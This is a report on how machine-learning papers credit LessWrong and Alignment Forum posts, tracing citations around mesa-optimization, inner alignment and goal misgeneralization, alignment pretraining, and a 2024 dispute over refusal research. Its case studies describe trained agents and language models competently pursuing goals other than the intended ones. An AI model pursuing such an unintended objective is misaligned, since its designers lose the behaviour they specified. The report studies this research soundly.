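# Whether machine-learning papers cite and credit LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

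## How forum posts and machine-learning papers give credit

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where people publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Many ideas in the field first appeared there as forum posts, which readers can comment and vote on but which don't go through formal peer review. Machine-learning researchers later used some of these ideas in papers. This report examines whether those papers credit the posts. To credit someone is to acknowledge publicly that they supplied an idea, a term, an experimental design or a result.

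### Where the work appears and who checks it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about human rationality, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can sign up and write, but according to LessWrong's guide for new users, moderators read each newcomer's first post and first comment before it is published, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. After publication, readers' votes largely decide what gets attention. The usual advice to voters is to upvote whatever they want to see more of, so a high score measures interest at least as much as correctness.

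The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The LessWrong team runs it, and every post there also appears on LessWrong. Posting to the Alignment Forum is much more restricted than posting to LessWrong. In 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. Other people could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong while they waited up to three days for a decision. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. In the discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone who hands out invitations compared a member to a curator and said that most people with posts on the site are not members.

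The forum's organisers meant it as an alternative to journals and conferences. Among its advantages they list "distributed rating of quality", which they liken to peer review. The likeness is fairly loose, because forum readers rate what they happen to read and nobody has the job of asking an author whether an earlier source is missing.

arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, papers that their authors make public before peer review or without it. Moderators screen what researchers upload, but they do not referee it.

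Refereeing in machine learning happens mostly at conferences, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. Outsiders can submit papers, within limits. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows each author only one paper on which no author has yet published at a major venue in the field. The reviewers are other researchers, and reviewers and authors don't see each other's names. ICLR's programme chairs describe the reviewers' task as judging whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they matter. Reviewers also have to consider whether the paper, through its citations, places its work properly in the existing literature.

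Google Scholar is a search engine for academic writing. Its software finds documents on the web and counts how often each work appears in their reference lists. Nobody at Google Scholar judges the quality of the work. A work's citation count depends on whether the software indexes it, which means recording the document and its citations. A forum post that the software misses can have influenced a dozen papers and still have no citation count.

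### What a citation does

An author who cites a source names it in the text and lists it at the end, so readers can check it. The entry usually has a date, so it also records who published first. Each citation also adds one to a count that people use to judge the cited researcher. A common measure, the h-index, is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's works have at least *h* citations each. Ten influential posts that no citation index has recorded add nothing to their author's h-index.

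Publication also works as a signal. ICLR's chairs write that institutions use conference acceptance to help decide who gets jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. Forum authors start without that signal, so citations of their posts are one of the few ways for their work to be considered in these decisions.

An acknowledgement gives weaker credit than a citation. Authors thank people for comments, conversations or money, usually in one sentence that doesn't link names to ideas, and citation counts don't include it. It also appears later. NeurIPS (2026) requires a reference list in every submission but tells authors to leave out acknowledgements, since these could reveal who wrote the paper. Reviewers may therefore notice a missing citation, but they have no way to notice a missing acknowledgement.

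Adopting someone's term is good evidence of influence, but a term can spread without credit to its source, and its meaning can shift. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose terms did spread, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that other people might come to use them differently, which was one reason for putting a glossary at the end of the paper that introduced them.

Machine-learning conferences differ in how firmly they expect authors to cite work that has not been peer reviewed. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) has the most demanding wording. For 2026, it expects authors to cite "all sources that inspired and informed their work", though its organisers add that failure to cite an arXiv paper should not be the sole reason for rejection. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide excuses authors who did not know of a paper outside peer-reviewed proceedings and journals. It strongly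 encourages authors who did know of one to cite it, but reviewers may not reject a submission for lacking a comparison with that paper. ICML wants authors to cite and discuss the relevant earlier work, but accepts that citing all of it is often unnecessary. For work without peer review, it leaves the decision to judgement and the habits of the subfield.

These rules were written with arXiv papers in mind. A forum post is further from peer review than an arXiv paper, so its author can hardly expect stronger protection. A researcher who knows of a relevant post and doesn't cite it goes against the spirit of all three policies but risks very little.

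### Four ways credit can fall short

A credit gap is a difference between what a source contributed and what later authors say it contributed. An invented example makes the different kinds easier to see. In 2020, a forum user called Brandt writes a post imagining a warehouse robot that learns to handle fragile parcels gently. Every fragile parcel in training has a blue sticker, so Brandt proposes moving the stickers to sturdy parcels afterwards to test whether the robot responds to fragility or to stickers. Brandt never builds anything. Three years later, a university team that has read the post trains such a robot, moves the stickers and publishes the result.

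The team can give full credit in two sentences: "Brandt (2020) proposed moving the stickers after training. We run this test on a real robot." The team loses nothing by this, since it still contributes the robot and the result, which Brandt did not produce. It might give partial credit by writing "Several people have raised related concerns," followed by seven names, including Brandt's. It gives no credit if it writes "we introduce the sticker test" and lists no post.

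The last version is the clearest gap in credit because it has no citation. A reader can't trace the idea to Brandt and will assume that it dates from 2023.

The team might instead cite a later paper, such as a 2022 survey with a paragraph on Brandt's proposal. This is often innocent, because the team may have first read about the idea in the survey, or may expect reviewers to trust a refereed paper more than a web page. But the survey's writers get the citation, and the idea looks two years newer than it is. Readers can still trace the idea to Brandt through the survey's references, if the survey cites Brandt.

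Some citations don't say what the source supplied, as in the list of seven names. Brandt is cited there, and in any tally that citation counts as much as the full two-sentence version. To find this gap, someone has to read the sentence around the citation and compare it with the post, because a search of reference lists won't show it.

Renaming an idea can also hide its origin. If the team calls the procedure "attribute transfer probing", people who search for that name will not find Brandt's post, and people who know the post may not recognise its idea in the paper. There is nothing wrong with a new name, and sometimes the old one was bad, but leaving out the old name does harm that one footnote could prevent.

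This assumes that the team had read the post. If it had not, Brandt contributed nothing to the paper, and the overlap is a coincidence that the team could acknowledge with a line in the next version. ECCV's organisers explicitly allow for similar ideas developed independently. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove a credit gap without evidence that the authors knew the source, such as a shared co-author, a borrowed term or a thank-you note.

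### Mesa-optimization, inner alignment and goal misgeneralization

The best-documented test of these habits concerns a few related ideas about what a trained AI system ends up aiming for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave several of them their names.

They start from a strict definition of an optimizer: a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on some objective, where the system explicitly represents that objective. Good results alone do not qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it searches for nothing; the searching was done by whoever designed it. Training a neural network does count, because the training algorithm searches through possible settings of the network for ones that perform well. Usually the network that comes out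 is more like the bottle cap. Mesa-optimization is the case in which the trained network itself runs a search, with an objective of its own. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*: one level below the training algorithm, not one above.)

The objective used in training and the one inside the network can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the base objective and the second the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers wanted.

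Sales work is an everyday example. A firm keeps the salespeople who bring in the most revenue and lets the others go. One who stays plans every day around earning commission. As long as commission follows revenue, this person looks like a model employee. Then the firm launches products that pay high commission but bring in little revenue, and the same person, as skilful as ever, sells mostly those. The firm had selected for revenue but got someone who was after commission, and it could not have told the difference from the old sales figures.

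Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes, where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical scores. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may navigate expertly to the red objects. In the second case, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". On AXRP, Hubinger gave the same example with a green arrow that always marks the end of the maze in training and is somewhere in the middle later.

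Later papers used the name goal misgeneralization for this pattern, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It is close to a failure of inner alignment, but not identical. Researchers can observe goal misgeneralization by watching where the agent goes, whereas mesa-optimization is a claim about what happens inside the network. Credit is hard to settle here because the ideas overlap. A researcher who studies the behaviour can fairly say that it does not depend on mesa-optimizers, but may still have taken the maze example from people who wrote about mesa-optimizers.

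The 2019 paper also built on earlier work. Machine-learning researchers had long known that models can fail when conditions change, and Hubinger and colleagues present their problem as a special case of the "reward-result gap", which Jan Leike and co-authors had described in a 2018 preprint.

### One work, published twice

*Risks from Learned Optimization* exists both as a paper and as a series of forum posts. Hubinger, under the user name evhub (2019), published the opening post on the Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019. The paper is dated 11 June, but the post already describes the series as a version of the paper, with one post per section, so the forum text is not an early draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that supported the research, directs readers of its page for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* to arXiv, the Alignment Forum and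 LessWrong. A later author who learned the ideas from the posts can therefore reasonably cite the arXiv paper, since it has the same authors and argument and is a normal academic reference.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is a decent example of how to credit informal sources. Of its 35 references, three are forum posts, four are blog posts and one is a page on Arbital, a wiki. It cites a blog post by Daniel Filan for its bottle cap example. A footnote gives the earlier term "optimization daemons", cites Yudkowsky's page on it and explains that the authors hope to replace the term because it makes the systems sound too human.

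In its acknowledgements, the authors thank 13 people by name for feedback on earlier versions but don't specify what any of them contributed. Eight of the 13 do not appear as authors anywhere in the reference list.

Even a correct citation can leave unclear who on a team contributed what. Hubinger says that Chris van Merwijk came up with "mesa-optimization" and that he himself came up with "inner alignment". Hubinger, van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally to the forum series, and Scott Garrabrant is the fifth author of the paper. The usual short citation, "Hubinger et al.", gives only Hubinger's name for both terms.

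The work's early influence was also hard to measure, even though it was published twice. A researcher who reviewed the series on the forum while working with Hubinger found 8 citations in Google Scholar and 62 Alignment Forum posts that linked to it. The reviewer said this was because most of the people it influenced seldom published papers.

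## Whom the goal misgeneralization papers cite

Two papers from 2022 brought goal misgeneralization into the machine-learning literature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, presented experiments at ICML. It cites forum posts for several of its ideas. Later that year, *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, offered a broader definition and more examples. It cites two forum posts, neither of which is about goal misgeneralization.

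### The experiments and their sources

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the team then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always led to the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it.

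Lee Sharkey, one of the authors, came up with the CoinRun demonstration. Other experiments in the paper started on the Alignment Forum.

In Keys and Chests, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The researchers trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The paper says that Matthew Barnett "first suggested" this environment and cites his 2019 forum post. That is a proper citation, but it would lead a reader to think that Barnett supplied only the environment. In the post, he also proposed the switch from plentiful chests to plentiful keys and predicted that the agent would end up hoarding keys.

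"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that one of its maze experiments implements "an idea from Hubinger", and it cites a forum post containing the green-arrow maze that Hubinger later described on AXRP. The experiment used a piece of cheese instead, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to that corner.

Besides the maze, Hubinger's post contains a call for someone to demonstrate an inner alignment failure and a plan for doing it. The plan is to train an agent by reinforcement learning where several possible goals earn the same reward, then test it where those goals lead to different behavior. Hubinger also suggested PPO, the standard training algorithm that the team used. The plan fits CoinRun and the other game experiments as well as it fits the cheese. Yet the team writes in its statement of contributions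 that Koch and Langosco "independently proposed the idea" of demonstrating goal misgeneralization. This presumably means independently of each other, but readers wouldn't learn from it that Hubinger had publicly asked for such a demonstration in 2019. This is probably the largest credit gap in the paper, though the team narrows it somewhat by thanking Hubinger and Rohin Shah in the acknowledgements for guidance throughout the project.

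The paper gives no source for a second maze experiment. The team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The experiment closely resembles the red-door example in "Risks from Learned Optimization". Testing colour against shape is obvious enough that the team may have thought of it themselves, but they knew the earlier work well.

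The reference list also contains a small error, dating Hubinger's maze post to 2020. Forum records put it on 23 September 2019, three days before Barnett's post, which was a response to it. Anyone who goes by the reference list will think Barnett's post came first.

### Capabilities and goals

Langosco et al.'s paper centers on the distinction between goal misgeneralization and a plain loss of competence. They write that Hubinger et al. and Vladimir Mikulik were "perhaps the first" to make this distinction explicitly.

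Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring how well a system copes with new situations on separate axes for capabilities and alignment. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because people might prefer a system that gets totally confused to one that competently does the wrong thing. Mikulik had worked this out with Hubinger and other co-authors on "Risks from Learned Optimization", but it "did not find a natural place" in that arXiv paper. The forum post therefore adds to the arXiv paper, and the ICML paper was right to cite both.

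The word "perhaps" was justified, because Mikulik did not claim to be first and matched the two failures to what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called benign and malign failures in an earlier essay. The ICML paper doesn't cite that essay, but it does cite a different Christiano essay, from 2016, and Yudkowsky's page on optimization daemons as early "public non-academic discussions" of related concerns.

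They also solved a problem that Mikulik had left open, which was how to tell the two failures apart by measurement. Their definition, built on a framework that Laurent Orseau and co-authors published in 2018, compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. The first treats the agent as pursuing some goal *R*, and averages over the possible goals:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the probability given to each goal before seeing the path. The second explanation, p_dev(τ), is calculated in the same way for "devices", which are fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with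 about 0.07 for a policy that had lost its competence. The authors admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, but none of the posts they cite contains anything like it.

### Three versions and two names

The proceedings paper has just under 60 references. Four are Alignment Forum posts and one is LessWrong's tag page on mesa-optimization. The total could be higher than five, because the essays by Christiano and by Jessica Taylor are cited with shortened web addresses that don't show where they were published.

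Koch, Langosco and colleagues had posted a first version on arXiv a year earlier, in 2021, as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They revised the arXiv text again after the conference version.

| | 2021 preprint | ICML 2022 | Revised arXiv text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the failure | objective robustness failure | goal misgeneralization | goal misgeneralization |
| Source given for that name | Hubinger's 2020 forum post | none | Shah's forthcoming paper |
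| Alignment Forum posts cited | 4 of 36 references | 4 of just under 60 | 4 of about 60 |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano on the early history | not cited | cited | cited |

Koch and colleagues cited almost the same number of forum posts in the ICML version as in their 2021 preprint, but they changed the wording around the citations. In the preprint they called the work of Hubinger and colleagues "the main inspiration for this paper", a phrase missing from the ICML version. They also presented their list of the substitute goals an agent is likely to learn there as "following" Hubinger and colleagues. For the ICML version they rewrote the list and supported it with academic work on simplicity, shortcuts and reward. They changed their description of a term from one Hubinger "coined" to one Hubinger "used", and they added the early history. They don't explain the changes, but they may have expected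 reviewers to prefer academic references.

The old name for goal misgeneralization came from Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, and the new one came from Shah. In the proceedings version, Langosco and colleagues mention that they previously used another name, but they don't say who suggested the new one, and they thank Shah only for guidance. The revised arXiv version cites Shah's paper on the first page, listing it as "Forthcoming". Shah and colleagues don't discuss where the name came from either. Someone who reads the ICML paper and then Shah's would probably credit the name to Langosco's team by mistake, because that team published first.

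In the revised text, the authors give two reasons for having a separate term. Mesa-optimization requires a search inside the model, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal without one. The new term also ties the problem to research on generalization, which machine-learning researchers already know.

Both reasons are good, and the first had already been discussed on the forum. In a comment under Hubinger's 2019 post, Shah objected that these failures can occur without internal search, and that one could instead infer the agent's goal by taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as having goals when doing so helps predict its behavior. By January 2020, another forum post, written after a conversation with Shah, had proposed the name "malign generalization" on similar grounds. Koch and colleagues based their 2021 definition on the intentional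 stance, citing Dennett and thanking Shah. Neither 2022 paper cites the comment or the post, though few researchers would think to cite a forum comment even when it contains the argument they need.

### Whether they were first

In their abstract, Langosco and colleagues claim "the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization". The abstract in the official ICML record reads "first explicit empirical demonstrations", as did an earlier ICML listing for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey.

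The extra word matters because older results can also fit the description. Shah and colleagues reinterpret several from image classification. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and co-authors deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to label an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow. In 2018, dermatology researchers noticed that their software was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. One can describe both systems as competently detecting the wrong thing.

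Langosco and colleagues' unqualified claim to the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization is too strong under Shah's wider definition. It looks right when limited to deep reinforcement learning, as they limit it later in the paper. Hubinger would have had little reason to call for a demonstration in 2019 if a well-known one had existed.

They also claim that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". This is defensible only because of the words "focus" and "academic". "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the failure and argues that it could be catastrophic, as the ICML authors acknowledge, but its main subject is mesa-optimization. Barnett's post and Hubinger's maze post are about demonstrating this failure, but the word "academic" excludes them. Someone who reads only the opening sections will think the problem had barely been studied, because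 the discussion of Mikulik, Yudkowsky and Christiano comes on the eighth page.

### What the DeepMind team cites

Shah and colleagues cite "Risks from Learned Optimization" in their introduction, next to the ICML paper, for the idea that a system can pursue an unintended goal even if its designers specified the right one. They also name both works when they explain what their definition adds, which is that it requires neither reinforcement learning nor an internal search. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting can achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal.

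This lets them include language models. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples in which the model asks the user for the missing values in an arithmetic problem with exactly two unknown variables. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. Examples like this go well beyond the forum proposals, and the team deserves credit for them.

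They describe the earlier work less carefully. In the related-work section, they write that Hubinger and colleagues introduced mesa-optimization, "a type of goal misgeneralization". This is wrong by the original definition, because a model that searches for ways to achieve exactly the intended objective is still a mesa-optimizer, and its goal need not misgeneralize. The ICML authors treat the two as distinct. The mistake also affects credit, because it makes the 2019 work look like a narrow special case, when Hubinger and colleagues had described capabilities generalizing without the objective, though in models that search.

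In the next paragraph, Shah and colleagues write that people "often" refer to the two kinds of alignment problem as "outer" and "inner", but they give no citation for either word. Their next reference is to a 2018 DeepMind essay, from which they take a different set of terms. They had just cited Hubinger and colleagues for mesa-optimization and could easily have repeated that citation for "outer" and "inner".

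Their reference list has 57 entries, including two Alignment Forum posts. One, by Beth Barnes and co-authors, is about debate, a method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The other is Christiano's "What failure looks like", which they cite for the idea that one AI failure could set off others. They also cite two essays on Medium, a blogging site. Although they evidently had no objection to informal sources, they left out the forum posts closest to their own subject.

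Shah knew about at least some of that work, which suggests a credit gap rather than a coincidence. Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, covered Mikulik's distinction in September 2019 and environments for studying inner alignment failures a week later. The gap is fairly modest, though. The reference list includes the paper that Mikulik's post grew out of, and Shah was also contributing ideas to this area. Hubinger's 2019 post mentions that Shah had recently developed a similar proposal for an experiment.

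### What gets passed on

Shah and colleagues were also among the first to cite the ICML paper, and they did not cite the forum posts. They credit Langosco and colleagues with demonstrations in three environments: CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests. They also cite the researchers who built CoinRun, but they give no separate citation for Maze or Keys and Chests, so neither Barnett's name nor Hubinger's maze post appears. This is normal practice, and a patient reader can still follow the citations from Shah to Langosco to Barnett. But if a later author cites only the two 2022 papers, as is natural, citation indexes will not count that as a citation of Barnett.

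Both papers cite the arXiv version of "Risks from Learned Optimization", so that citation is a weak test of whether they credit forum work. Four posts, one each by Mikulik and Barnett and two by Hubinger, are a stronger test because the ICML paper could cite them only as forum posts. The ICML paper cites all four, and the DeepMind paper cites none.

None of the forum authors seems to have complained in public about either paper. I inferred the gaps from reference lists and from comparing the texts, and the forum authors may not see them as gaps. Hubinger and Shah both advised the first project, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had supported "Risks from Learned Optimization", helped to fund it. The team posted its results to the forum as *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's user name), and the researcher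 Neel Nanda called it "really great work". Forum authors had been asking for these experiments for almost two years, and may have cared more about seeing the results than about how the paper credited them.

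## What other reference lists and credit disputes show

Two papers on one subject can't show how machine-learning authors treat forum posts in general. A count across many papers would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Counting citations of the forums

The closest studies leave the forums out or measure something other than citations. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the field, covers only peer-reviewed research, though it calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "central platforms" for certain communities and says a truly comprehensive analysis would include them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship rather than citations.

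*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is about research rigour, but its pilot study is a useful warning about small samples. The researchers checked ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none of them. Even so, they could only put the true share below 27.8%. That limit comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval. If none of *n* randomly chosen papers has some feature, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true frequency is

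z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For ten papers, the upper limit is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. The same limit would apply if someone opened ten alignment papers and found no forum citations. Lowering it to 5% would take 73 papers in a row without one.

A larger count is feasible, because the London School of Economics (LSE) has done one for its own blogs. LSE (2017) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found more than 800 journal articles and books that cited one of its posts, and the number was growing each year. The same search for LessWrong would be a decent start, though it would miss most citations in preprints. A one-off analysis in late 2023 counted links between LessWrong's own posts, but these links measure influence inside the forum.

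Missing citations are also common in machine learning generally. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) collected 21,598 submissions and found that reviewers had pointed out missing references in 7,528 of them, about 35%. Carelessness is therefore a reasonable first guess when a paper leaves out a relevant forum post. The 35% excludes missing forum posts, though, because the study discarded any link from a reviewer that didn't lead to a scientific paper.

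Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, wrote in a funding appeal that the site has had a large impact on policy conversations "despite often not being directly cited". This may well be true, but it is about policy, not machine-learning papers, and an organisation raising money has a reason to claim influence that nobody can measure.

### How two recent papers cite informal work

The two papers below both cite a forum post, so their reference lists can show how authors use these posts but not how many papers cite them.

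The first is "Mind the Gap!", which cites a 2022 post about outer and inner misalignment and lists the post's author as "Alignment Forum". Readers can follow the link to the post, and a search for forum citations would count the entry, but the list doesn't credit the person who wrote it, and indexing software has no name to match.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give much fuller credit in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch to test whether text about AI in the training data affects their behavior. The baseline model chose the misaligned action on 45% of test questions. Adding about 1% of text in which AI systems behave well cut this to 9%, while adding a similar amount of text about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

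They call the harmful version of this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment" and cite a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner for the term. In their acknowledgements, they credit informal sources more generously than most authors do. They write that essays by Turner, the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith influenced "multiple aspects of our experimental design" and that the paper "would not have materialised" without them.

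Some of this credit would be better placed elsewhere in the paper. Tice and colleagues cite Turner's essay in the main text, where they introduce the term, but they cite the other three only in the acknowledgements, which reviewers at a conference like NeurIPS would not see. They also don't say in that passage which essay influenced which part of the design.

The essays also show how searching for web addresses can undercount forum citations. The entry for janus's "Simulators" (2022), which describes language models as simulators that can play many characters, lists the Alignment Forum and LessWrong as its place of publication, but adds that the post links to a version on another site. The search would have missed a citation to that version. The entry for Carlsmith's essay points to a personal website, and the one for nostalgebraist's points to Tumblr, although forum writers treat nostalgebraist's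 essay as part of their own discussion.

### Earlier posts and independent discovery

Others wrote on this subject before Turner. Roger Dearnaley, who had been writing about it on LessWrong since 2023, compiled a history in *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*. In May 2023, Beren Millidge argued for removing alignment research from training data. In January 2024, Dearnaley suggested training models on fiction about well-behaved AI. Millidge wrote about the possibilities of synthetic training data in May 2024, and that September Antonio Clarke proposed steering models' behaviour by choosing their training data carefully.

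Tice and colleagues cite none of these posts in their main text, but they thank Dearnaley in a list of more than 40 people who helped with discussion, feedback or support.

Dearnaley's proposal could plausibly have influenced Tice and colleagues' experiments through Aaron Silverbook's Hyperstition AI, which won a $5,000 grant in 2025 to produce stories about well-behaved AI. Dearnaley describes that project as implementing his idea. Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook's team for hundreds of thousands of stories, which they used in some of their experiments. If Dearnaley's account is right, they credited the people who supplied the stories but not the person who had proposed writing them, a small omission that one more reference would have fixed. The posts contain nothing like the experiments, in which each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

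It is harder to say where Turner got the idea. When Dearnaley asked him, Turner could not recall whether he had read the earlier posts by Dearnaley or Millidge. He may have forgotten their influence or never seen them. Similarly, Dearnaley does not believe he had read Millidge's posts until another researcher, Seth Herd, pointed them out while Dearnaley was working on the history.

It is quite believable that Dearnaley and Turner arrived at the same proposal independently, because they had a common source. In February 2023, academic researchers published "Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences", which showed that labelling good behaviour throughout a model's initial training worked much better than several alternatives. Dearnaley has been enthusiastic about the approach since reading that paper, and Turner's essay cites it.

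A citation proves that authors knew of a source, but not that they read it carefully. When a citation is missing, even asking the person involved may not settle whether the authors knew of the source, as Dearnaley found with Turner.

Dearnaley has not complained about this. He was "delighted" by the paper, and three of its authors commented on drafts of his history. It is hard to find public disputes in which a forum author accuses a paper's authors of omitting a post and they respond. In the best-documented dispute, the accusation goes the other way.

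### The 2024 dispute over refusal research

In April 2024, Andy Arditi and co-authors published a forum post about what happens inside a language model when it refuses a request. The post had a section called "Citing this work" but did not cite "Representation Engineering", a closely related 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others. Hendrycks commented on Zou's behalf that one section of the paper "shows exactly this".

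Arditi replied that the paper had inspired the team and that they had read that section carefully before writing, but that their main result was different. This defence was awkward because it confirmed that they knew about the work they left out. Hendrycks answered that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, although he accepted that the norms for blog posts are weaker.

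On 29 April, the team added a related-work section that cited "Representation Engineering" and many other papers. They removed "Citing this work" to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. Arditi apologised for the omission and said the team had already planned to cite Zou's paper in its own, but rejected the claim that the two results were the same.

A day later, in a note in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi called the request for a citation "highly reasonable" and wrote that "it was our fault for not including one initially". Arditi also explained that the first reply had not addressed the request because the sentence "This should be cited" was not in the original comment. Hendrycks's side had added it later without saying so.

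Neel Nanda agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks then considered the matter resolved, provided the coverage was fair. Nanda co-wrote the NeurIPS paper that followed, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

A reader who knew everyone who wrote the post thought they had handled credit poorly at first and fixed it when pushed. The reader also thought the accusation of plagiarism was wrong, since changing an experiment and testing it on larger models is original work. That assessment seems about right. Forum voters were harsher on Hendrycks, and one of his comments quickly fell to −18. He complained that people were ganging up to bury an embarrassing oversight. A commenter from outside the research group replied that they had downvoted him simply because they disagreed.

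The same commenter had published an Alignment Forum post on a similar subject and believed it was the earliest work of its kind. If so, it came before both the paper Hendrycks was defending and the post he was criticising.

Hendrycks also argued more generally that forum authors may skip the related work as long as they don't expect anyone to cite them. If they could skip it and still expect citations, researchers would have a reason to post rough notes every day just to claim ideas. Arditi's team more or less accepted this for their own post by removing its "Citing this work" section.

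The argument is convincing when a post asks for citations, but it doesn't work as a general rule. Later authors should credit a post for an idea they took from it, even if the post has no references. Barnett's 2019 post would deserve its citation for Keys and Chests even if he had cited nobody. Hendrycks is right that there is a practical problem, though, because readers of a post that doesn't discuss earlier work have to find out for themselves whether its idea is new.

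### Whether forum writers neglect academic work

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, made a broader complaint on Twitter. He said people from LessWrong kept treating his work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a proposed solution and explaining why it failed, when he had meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems. CIRL is a mathematical framework in which a robot tries to help a person while uncertain about what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had similar experiences.

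Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL. He said that Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, had publicly presented CIRL as a solution, and that critics were responding to that. He also thought it odd to blame LessWrong for conversations held elsewhere when Hadfield-Menell had apparently never explained his view on the site. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had spent many hours explaining it to LessWrong people in person and saw little point in posting there.

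Lawrence Chan, another researcher, agreed with much of Habryka's reply but confirmed an important part of the complaint. Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended meaning to him several times, starting around 2017, and Chan had never written it up. Rohin Shah had written it up in a series of forum posts, saying that CIRL "is not meant to be a blueprint" for an aligned system. Chan took the fact that Shah needed to spell this out as evidence that the misunderstanding was widespread.

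Habryka is clearly right that forum writers did not ignore CIRL, since they wrote over 100 posts about it. But that count doesn't show that they described it correctly. Hadfield-Menell's complaint is better understood as one about misdescription. Work can go without full credit if it is misdescribed, even when everyone names the source.

Forum votes don't reliably correct such problems. In another discussion, a critic objected that a post had become one of the highest-rated ever on the Alignment Forum, although its evidence followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. Hubinger agreed that none of it was new but had upvoted the post anyway, partly because he likes to encourage forum users to engage with academic literature.

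The forum post "Alignment gaps", whose author works for the telecoms company Ericsson, compares four areas of alignment research with older academic work and concludes that alignment preprints often fail to cite relevant peer-reviewed papers. The strongest example is "AI safety via debate", the preprint that proposed having AI systems argue in front of a human judge. According to the post, the preprint doesn't mention some two decades of research on formal debates between software agents, including rules for who may make which move and what counts as winning. Other researchers have since used that work to formalise AI debate, so it was evidently relevant.

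One reader objected that the post sometimes read like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one about mice. A paper that tries to explain neural networks, for instance, needn't discuss how people explain decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. The author replied that nobody has to cite everything, but that researchers should search briefly for closely related work, using similar keywords, and then mention what they find, explain why it doesn't apply, or build on it.

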